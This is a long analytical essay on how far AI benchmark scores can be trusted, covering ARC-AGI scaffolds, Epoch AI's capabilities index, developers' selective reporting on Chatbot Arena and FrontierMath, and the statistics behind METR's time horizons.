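GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost 30 points higher with an adapted scaffold than with the standard one. The standard scaffold carries forward any notes the model writes but discards the rest of its reasoning after each move. The adapted scaffold uses features from the model's own developer that keep the hidden reasoning from move to move and condense it when it grows too long. OpenAI had complained about the standard scaffold in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that using a uniform scaffold keeps comparisons fair. By September,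 ARC Prize was publishing scores from both scaffolds.

A buyer comparing companies may prefer the standard score. The adapted score seems a fairer measure of whether the system can learn an unfamiliar game, because a human player also remembers what they were thinking one move ago, and the adapted scaffold contains no advice about the games. By contrast, Zeng and colleagues built a scaffold that had older models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. They reported about 99% on the public games, but people had supplied much of the method.

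### Whether ARC-AGI refutes the charge

The ARC puzzles are secret, but their format is public and a computer can mark the answers, so developers can generate and train on as many practice puzzles as they like. In 2025 the organisers noticed that models used the puzzles' colour code correctly even though nobody had explained it, which suggests the models had seen a lot of ARC material.

Very small systems also do surprisingly well. Mithil Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It scored 44% on public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model reached 35.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 competition's public leaderboard. That is about twelve times o3's score in 2025, yet o3 could write software and answer questions about law, which a model trained only on grid puzzles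 cannot do. The two models faced different sets of puzzles, but the gap in their scores is far too large for that to matter much. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore not enough to show general ability.

Results from July 2026 suggest the same. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on one test of novel problems but 7.8% on the same organisers' next test. Some of the gap arose because the model's reasoning was discarded, but even tripling the lower score would leave it below 25%.

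Then GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 within two months. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. Astra kept compact, algebra-like notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take next.

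Practice on similar games may well have helped, but Astra still had to discover the rules of each new game, and it did so with less trial and error than most people. That is an ability to learn, and it is much broader than remembering answers or even applying a known method. It is unclear how broad this ability is, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize points this out and says it does not regard Astra as artificial general intelligence.

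A commercial video game offers a partial check, because its makers designed it to entertain people. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a deck-building strategy game, and then its 2026 sequel, which the models knew less about. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Astra won 35% of its runs at the sequel's hardest setting, where top human players win an estimated 95%. So the skill carried over to a fairly new game, but not at the level of the best human players.

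Marcus accepted that the ARC result was impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he said the key question was how robust the new ability is, predicted many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and repeated his suspicion that models do best where a computer can verify the answer. The ARC scores are compatible with all of this, because a computer can verify the answers in ARC-AGI-3.

### Scores that rise together

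In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus accuses enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. A model can excel at several particular things without being good at everything. Defenders of benchmarks point out that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others that look quite different, which would be odd if each score came from separate, narrow training.

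The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on this regularity. It gives each model a single ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

*S* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. If the slope *a* is 0.2, a model ten points above the difficulty should score about 88%, and a model ten points below it about 12%. With a steeper slope, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a smaller range of ability, so the benchmark saturates sooner.

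Epoch AI's software estimates *C* and *D* by finding the values that best reproduce all the known scores together. It can place two models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a rating. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between ratings are meaningful.

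| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (later version) | November 2024 | 129 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 159 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The individual values are rough. A table that Epoch AI published with the mid-2026 figures gives a range of 158 to 169 for Claude Fable 5, but the rise over two years is far larger than the width of that range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that Claude Fable 5.2 is above the trend for models that reason before answering, which was already steeper than the previous trend, but that its score is a single data point.

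One number per model predicts its scores on different benchmarks fairly well, but would predict them badly if models had only a set of unrelated skills. This is good evidence against the crudest version of the objection, that developers prepare for one famous test at a time and nothing else improves.

### What the correlation leaves unexplained

Scores in different fields can also rise together because the same companies spend more on all of them. A leading AI company can buy practice material for mathematics, law and chemistry in the same year. Its model will then do better in all three, even if nothing it learns in one field helps in another. The model is more useful in those fields, but the correlation between its scores gives no assurance that it will do better in a field for which nobody bought practice material.

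The benchmarks may also be too alike for agreement between them to be strong evidence of general ability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. They applied a principle from psychology that two tests of reasoning should agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of knowledge. For abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks with different labels often agreed about as closely as benchmarks with the same label.

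One benchmark meant to measure social bias produced model rankings closer to those from the reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. In some cases, rankings agreed more closely between tests with the same format, such as multiple choice, than between tests on the same subject.

An enthusiast can read this as a sign of one broad ability behind all the scores, much as psychologists infer general intelligence from correlations between people's results on different tests. A skeptic can say that the benchmarks mostly measure skill at taking benchmarks. The study can't show which is right, partly because Desai and colleagues used only single-reply tests that a computer could score. Their results therefore can't show whether the agreement would extend to long or open-ended work.

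The Epoch index has much the same limitation. If a model's ability is *C* on most work but higher by *g* on tasks a computer can mark, an index built from those tasks measures *C* + *g*. If *g* is the same for all models, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 are still a 24-point difference in *C*. But if *g* grows with each generation, as developers put more effort into training on checkable tasks, some of those points are only growth in *g*.

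Epoch AI acknowledges that its index has the same limitations as the benchmarks it uses, and that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, *g* already differs between companies, and the index makes open-weight models look closer to the leading models than they are.

Some evidence suggests that the gap *g* is above zero even for the leaders. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with one attempt at each and about as much context as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results, and that none could reliably meet Epoch's standards. Eleven tasks at one organisation are a small sample, and a single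 round of testing can't show whether the gap is growing. Finding out would require testing several generations of models on work graded by people, such as METR's judgement tasks or the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

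## Who chooses the tests and reports the results

AI companies usually announce a new model with a table of scores that they measured and selected themselves. Even if every score is accurate and no test answers leaked, the selection can make the model look more capable than it is.

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks featured, 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements. Even the most popular, a US mathematics contest called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A buyer comparing two models may therefore find few tests in common. Developers had also helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

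Developers also label the same benchmark differently. Only 54% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench presented it as a programming test. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "cost-efficient intelligence".

Baack and colleagues saw only what the companies published, so they cannot tell how many worse results the companies left out. Their data also cover a single year, which is too short to show whether companies are becoming more selective about what they report.

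### The best of many attempts

Suppose a laboratory tests 27 variants of a model, all equally good. Their scores will still differ by chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best one should come out at about

expected best = average + *k* × standard deviation

where *k* depends only on the number of variants. For 27 variants *k* is about 2.0. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the laboratory can expect to report a score 20 points above the average, although none of its variants is better than the others.

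| Variants tested | *k* | Expected gain if the standard deviation is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25 points |

Real variants also differ in quality, so picking the winner is partly good engineering. If half of the variance in scores came from real differences and half from luck, the winner would keep about 10 of its 20 points on a fresh round of the same test.

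### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from a real case. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it launched its Llama 4 models. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which also rates players in sports and online games. If *R* is a model's score, the chance that model A beats model B is

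*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

so a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes.

Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers could test many variants privately and publish only the best. Google had 10 private variants in early 2025, while academic laboratories had none.

Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site, so they were able to run an experiment by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

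Arena, which operates the site, replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the margins of error. That is true, but it doesn't help Arena's case much. Margins of about 20 points imply a standard deviation of roughly 10, so a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance, and a developer that publishes only its highest-scoring variant tends to report a score inflated by chance.

Arena answered better on the size of the effect. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 variants would add about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, these three estimates imply standard deviations of about 27, 65 and 5, so the two sides mostly disagree about the spread of scores.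 Arena added that visitors keep voting after a model's release, which gradually removes the luck from its score.

Developers whose models appear often on Arena also collect more of its visitors' prompts, an advantage that new votes cannot remove. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the total. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that imitates the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

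Arena said that its policy, public since March 2024, let any developer submit as many variants as the site had room for. It promised to state the policy more clearly and to mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena would also label the released model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. The main reform Singh and colleagues wanted was for Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, but Arena's plans did not include this.

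*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites the study and draws the broader conclusion that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers. That may well be true, but private testing is poor evidence for it, because picking the best of 27 scores would raise the reported result on any test, whatever it measures.

### Scaffolds, settings and comparisons

A company can also raise a score without changing the model. In Epoch AI tests reported by The Decoder, one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, depending on the settings. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores was even larger. On the Remote Labor Index, the models did not all have the same budget.

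Developers don't always run the whole test. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for GPT-5, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. A model that solved 350 tasks and would have failed all 23 that OpenAI left out would score 73.4% instead of 70%. Tasks are usually dropped because they don't run reliably. Epoch AI drops 16 itself and estimates that this hardly changes its results.

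Differences in test settings make it easy to publish a misleading comparison. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to the settings. A competitor could gain ten points relative to Claude, without improving its own model, by comparing its best result with Epoch AI's figure instead of Anthropic's.

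Readers often lack the details they would need to check reported results. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) checked eight well-known papers on agent benchmarks and found that none disclosed what the runs had cost or fully specified the software environment. Ghaderi did all the scoring alone in one pass, so the audit is only a rough guide.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

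Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024, when leading models solved under 2% of them. In December, OpenAI said its new model o3 had solved just over 25%. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until after the o3 announcement, and that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

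Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was still preparing as a held-out test. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems or reveal who had funded them. The contract had not barred Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them.

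OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that it trained on them. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by using it to choose between variants or scaffolds. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's figure of 25% but wrote that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test on the held-out problems. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI measured a score of about 10%. The released model, the settings and the selection of problems all differed from those in OpenAI's demonstration, so the lower score doesn't prove cheating, but it does show that a buyer could infer little from the 25%.

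Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they took part, and to publish the same information.

### What independent evaluators select

Evaluators with no model to sell also make choices that affect the results. They learn as little from a test on which every model will score zero for ten years as from a saturated one, so most of them, like METR, choose tasks just beyond what models can already do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that many benchmarks compare leading models with earlier models and not with people. If benchmark makers pick twenty abilities because they expect them to improve, someone who sees all twenty charts climb from 5% to 90% in two years may conclude that everything AI does is improving that fast.

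Filtering out tasks that current models solve can steepen the curve further. Suppose today's best model has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks. If the benchmark's makers run the model once and keep only the tasks it fails, about 500 will remain. The model starts with a score of zero on those tasks, and a new model that is no better will score about 50%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so makers can reduce this effect by keeping only tasks that a model fails several times.

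Thomas Kwa of METR accepts that its choice of tasks may introduce some bias, but considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than the figure for any one model. That defence fails if METR's longer tasks suit AI better than its shorter ones do, because the slope would then be biased too.

METR also doesn't publish time horizons for every model. In spring 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without one, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record. It cites limited capacity, and says it publishes an estimate for any public model once it is confident in the number. Parts of its report on Anthropic are also redacted. Because the trend follows the best results to date, a missing model affects it only if that model would have set a record. The omission then makes AI look less advanced until the next record.

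In October 2026 Epoch AI began publishing reviews of benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart reported that in one batch that month it graded one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and found too little information to judge four others. Epoch AI grades SWE-bench Verified as flawed, despite its name. The reviewers chose which benchmarks to examine, so the proportion they graded as flawed may not hold for benchmarks in general. But half of that batch lacked the information for a verdict, which fits Ghaderi's finding. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) points out that flawed questions can also change the order of models by promoting weak ones and penalising better ones.

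### Checks by outsiders

Independent runs suggest that developers rarely inflate their scores by much, at least on a well-known test. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on one model from each of eight developers, and none of its results differed significantly from the published scores. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI got 84.5%. The seven scores that developers measured themselves were on average about one point higher than Epoch AI's, which could easily be chance. A check this small would miss an inflation of two or three points, and it doesn't cover tests that a company left out of its announcement.

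METR chooses a scaffold on a small development set and then measures the model on separate tasks, running each six times. This keeps most of the luck in choosing a scaffold out of the final score. Outsiders have to trust the evaluator more when the questions are secret. METR keeps some of its tasks private but publishes its data and analysis code. Epoch AI publishes full transcripts for many of its runs, so anyone can see how a model reached an answer and how the software marked it. For FrontierMath, it publishes transcripts for only ten public problems, because the rest would leak the test.

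Independent testers still disagree about which model is best. In October 2026 Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* put Google's Gemini 4 Argon almost six points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, while Epoch AI's index ranked Astra higher. Both results may be correct, since the two organisations test different things. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests put the models in the same order. That is enough agreement to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to identify the best one.

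They agree much more closely on the direction of change. METR looks for dangerous abilities, and ARC Prize designs puzzles to expose what models still can't do. Both have recorded steep gains, even though they don't sell models.

### Levels, rankings and trends

Selection distorts a ranking if it helps some companies more than others, but it distorts a trend only if the bias grows or shrinks over time.

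| Selection effect | Level | Ranking | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing only favourable benchmarks | Too high | Distorted | Distorted only if companies become choosier |
| Publishing the best of many variants | Too high | Distorted if some test more variants | One jump, then little |
| Choosing the best scaffold and budget | Too high for ordinary use | Distorted if setups differ | Too steep if budgets grow |
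| Seeing the questions in advance | Too high | Favours whoever saw them | One jump |
| Building tests just beyond current ability | Too low at launch | Penalises models used as filters | Too steep |
| Leaving some models untested | Unaffected for tested models | Incomplete | Little effect on the record line |

Private testing of variants poorly explains years of rising scores. In the example above, a company gains about 20 points by going from one variant to 27, but it would need roughly 20,000 variants to gain another 20. Larger budgets can raise scores for longer, but a customer who pays for the same budget gets the same improvement.

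The habit of building tests just beyond current AI ability is harder to correct. It affects honest evaluators as much as companies with a commercial interest, and keeping questions private or publishing transcripts doesn't remove it. Evaluators could avoid it by drawing tasks at random from work that people already do, whether or not AI seems close to being able to do them, and then giving the same tasks to several generations of models.

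## How a time horizon is calculated, and how far the number can be trusted

METR calculates a time horizon by measuring how long people take to do each task in a collection and how often a model succeeds at it, then fitting a curve that relates the two. Critics have objected to the human timings, the curve, the small number of long tasks and the use of hours as a unit. Some of the figures that best support these objections come from METR's own staff and statisticians.

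### The calculation

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them on its tasks. According to METR, they have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and are told to finish as quickly as possible. METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives slow outliers less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long instead of two and a half. When METR has no usable human time, it relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of such tasks at 29%.

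METR then runs the model several times on each task and records every pass and failure. To turn these results into a time horizon, it assumes that the chance of success falls along a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve common in educational testing:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is 50%), and *β* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that no single kind of task dominates the result.

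The same formula, rearranged, gives the horizon at any other success rate:

horizon at rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a horizon of 55 minutes at a 50% success rate and 20 minutes at 80%. At 80%, 1/*p* − 1 is 1/4, so (1/4)^(1/*β*) must equal 20/55, which makes *β* about 1.37. At 99%, 1/*p* − 1 is 1/99, so the horizon is just under two minutes.

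| Success rate | Implied horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|
| 50% | 55 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 11 minutes |
| 95% | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes |

Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, point out that release dates play no part in calculating the horizons. The line would have been flat if models had stopped improving, so the exponential growth comes from the models' results.

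### What 50% means, and why nobody measures 99%

Marcus and Davis think 50% is too low a bar. The table shows that the same model can have a time horizon of nearly an hour or of two minutes, depending on the success rate required. In his January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa accepts much of this objection. He writes that a horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

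METR doesn't have enough data for the obvious remedy, which is to publish the 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the 228 that METR had in total after enlarging its suite that month. A 99% reliable model would fail only about three of those 300, so a handful of broken tasks could outnumber the genuine failures. If faults made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

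The two-minute figure in the table is therefore only an extrapolation, and it is very sensitive to the 80% horizon used. METR originally estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at around 15 minutes. Using 15 minutes instead of 20 in the formula reduces the 99% horizon to about 45 seconds.

The choice of curve also matters. Suppose an agent's risk of making a fatal mistake is the same for every minute of task length. Its chance of success then halves with each additional *h* minutes, so *p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *t* is the task length and *h* is the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is 55 minutes, the 80% horizon is 18 minutes, close to METR's figure, but the 99% horizon is only 48 seconds. In a March 2026 note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry tried a more flexible version called a Weibull curve, in which the risk can rise or fall during the task. It predicted results on unseen tasks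 about as well as METR's own curve. The 99% horizon depends on which of the two curves is right, and that cannot be determined from the data.

METR expects the trend to hold at higher reliability because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. Kwa acknowledges that they are not fully independent, and that doing better on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

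In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss argued that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. If a model has an 80% chance on a typical half-hour task, it might have a 97% chance on an easy one and 31% on an equally atypical hard one, which average 64%. The tasks would have to be shorter for the model to average 80% across tasks of the same length. Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon, defined this way, at 0.8 minutes.

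METR's side replied that its curve already covers all tasks of a given length, easy and hard, so it comes close to Moss's preferred definition. Moss then withdrew his description of METR's method, though he still doubted that it matched his. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in METR's estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. The dispute leaves the 80% horizon uncertain by a large factor in both directions. Moss himself concluded that the data provide little evidence on this question, and that the answer depends largely on the analyst's prior assumptions.

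The 50% figure could mean that a model has even odds on every task of that length, or that it always completes half of them and always fails the rest. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, repeated runs of one model on one task all passed or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if METR's curve were correct and the runs were independent.

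Retrying therefore helps less than you would expect from a 50% success rate. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. For GPT-5, assuming a 50% chance per attempt on the tasks with mixed results, the figure would be only about 63%. But the same pattern makes 50% a stronger standard than Marcus and Davis imply, because a user who learns which tasks a model always gets right can rely on it for those.

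### Hours as a unit of difficulty

Marcus and Davis also doubt that the time a person needs for a task is a sensible measure of how hard it is for a machine. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes a person several minutes, but a pocket calculator does it instantly. People recognise a friend's face at a glance, but it took researchers decades to get computers to do it.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this objection on METR's software tasks. They used the models' results to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, then compared that with the time humans took. Longer tasks were clearly harder over the whole suite, but difficulty hardly changed among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical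 on METR's graph.

Curves that allow for the flat stretch predicted unseen results better than METR's method on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. The correction mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of about 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. So hours are a reasonable unit for most of this suite, but the graph exaggerates the importance of some gains in the middle.

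Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model an ability score that isn't expressed in hours. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, which suggests that the steady climb is a real feature of the models' results. The match can't confirm the speed of the climb in hours, because Nguyen and Fithian chose the scale to fit METR's numbers.

Kwa reports one result that supports Marcus and Davis even within software. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why it didn't predict success.

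Hours also become harder to interpret as tasks get longer. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Cotra argues that much long work can be divided in a similar way. Several people can't usefully share the repair of one small bug, but a team can split a month-long software project into parts, and a project that takes years almost always consists of smaller ones. If agents could divide and coordinate such projects well, a model that reliably did 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it.

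Kwa also says it is unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who gets none. METR has no tasks that include such feedback. Anyone who extends the trend line to horizons of months or years has to decide what the number would mean.

### How the doubling time fell from seven months to under four

METR's original suite contained 170 tasks and gave a doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026, METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. It also changed the description or human time of another 53. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

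People quote a doubling time of 4.3 months, or 131 days, from this version. That figure covers a different period from the original seven-month estimate, so the difference between them does not by itself show that progress was far faster than METR first estimated.

| Task suite | Doubling time, models since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
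| Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |

The figure for the whole period didn't change, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. Recent models improved faster than older ones in both suites, so the evidence of acceleration doesn't depend on the revision. The new tasks did make that evidence look stronger, because they lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, making the trend line steeper.

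METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in kind from the old ones. It considers the new suite an improvement, and it may be right. But it had no strict rule for selecting the added tasks, so it could have chosen different ones just as honestly and reported a doubling time several weeks longer.

METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, about 7 if it doubles every 4.3 months, and about 10 if it doubles every 3.6 months. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is within the range of 107 to 161 days that METR gave for its January estimate of 4.3 months. Growth may have sped up again during 2026, but the difference between the two estimates is too small to establish that, especially since the tasks had changed again.

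### Claude Opus 4.6 at the edge of the test

The estimates are least reliable for the models that attract the most attention. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours. Two weeks later it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours.

METR's software had been penalising steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. This hardly matters for a model in the middle of the range, because plenty of easier and harder tasks constrain its curve. But Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on most of the suite, and no task was longer than 30 hours. With so little data on tasks it usually fails, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the horizon.

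The same weakness means that a model's horizon can fall when it does better on easy tasks. Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it had not actually done, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a very easy task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve drops more steeply and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

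The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new random samples from its task families, tasks and runs and measuring how much the estimate varies. The interval is so wide mainly because there are few long tasks. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, and four reliably.

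The pseudonymous author shash42 (2025) had made the same complaint about the original suite in *How to game the METR plot*. Only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models of the time. Most of these were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI companies were deliberately training for. One extra success in 14 raises the success rate on those tasks by seven percentage points. On a curve as steep as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, going from 50% to 57% at a given length corresponds to a horizon about 23% longer. The real effect would be smaller because the fit also uses all the other tasks, but a developer could still set a record with a little luck.

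Barry's note tests how the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 changes under other reasonable choices:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First published figure | 14.5 hours |
| After the correction | 12.0 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8.4 hours |
| Corrected for random error in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, corrected for random error | 5.3 hours |

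All the alternative estimates are shorter than the published figures. The shared slope is the best supported, since it predicted results on unseen tasks better than any other curve Barry tried. In March 2026, eight hours would have been a better single estimate than 14.5. Still, all of these values are inside or right at the edge of METR's published interval, so they should not have surprised readers who took the interval seriously.

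Kwa had asked people to take the uncertainty in time horizons seriously. Claude Opus 4.5 has a published horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but he said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He added that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last record.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. By then, METR could use those tasks to tell that a model had passed the top of the scale, but not by how much.

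### Witkin's case against the human baselines

Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were new to the code they worked on, besides being few in number and paid by the hour, which rewarded slow work. When METR compared its contractors with the maintainers of a software project, the maintainers fixed faults in it 5 to 18 times faster.

METR concedes that its human times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project. It describes its two-hour tasks as what a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours. If a maintainer works 5 to 18 times faster, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is equivalent to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time. This conversion is crude because the comparison covered only a few repairs, but it is a better guide for a company considering an agent for work its own experienced programmers do. The 12-hour figure is the relevant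 one for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer.

Other choices by METR make the horizons too short. METR ignores people's failed attempts because they often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task, but someone who gives up after six hours has still shown that the task takes them longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that including failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa notes that using ordinary averages would add about 25% to the average human times. Neither change would cancel a fivefold error, but Witkin lists only faults that make the models look better than they are.

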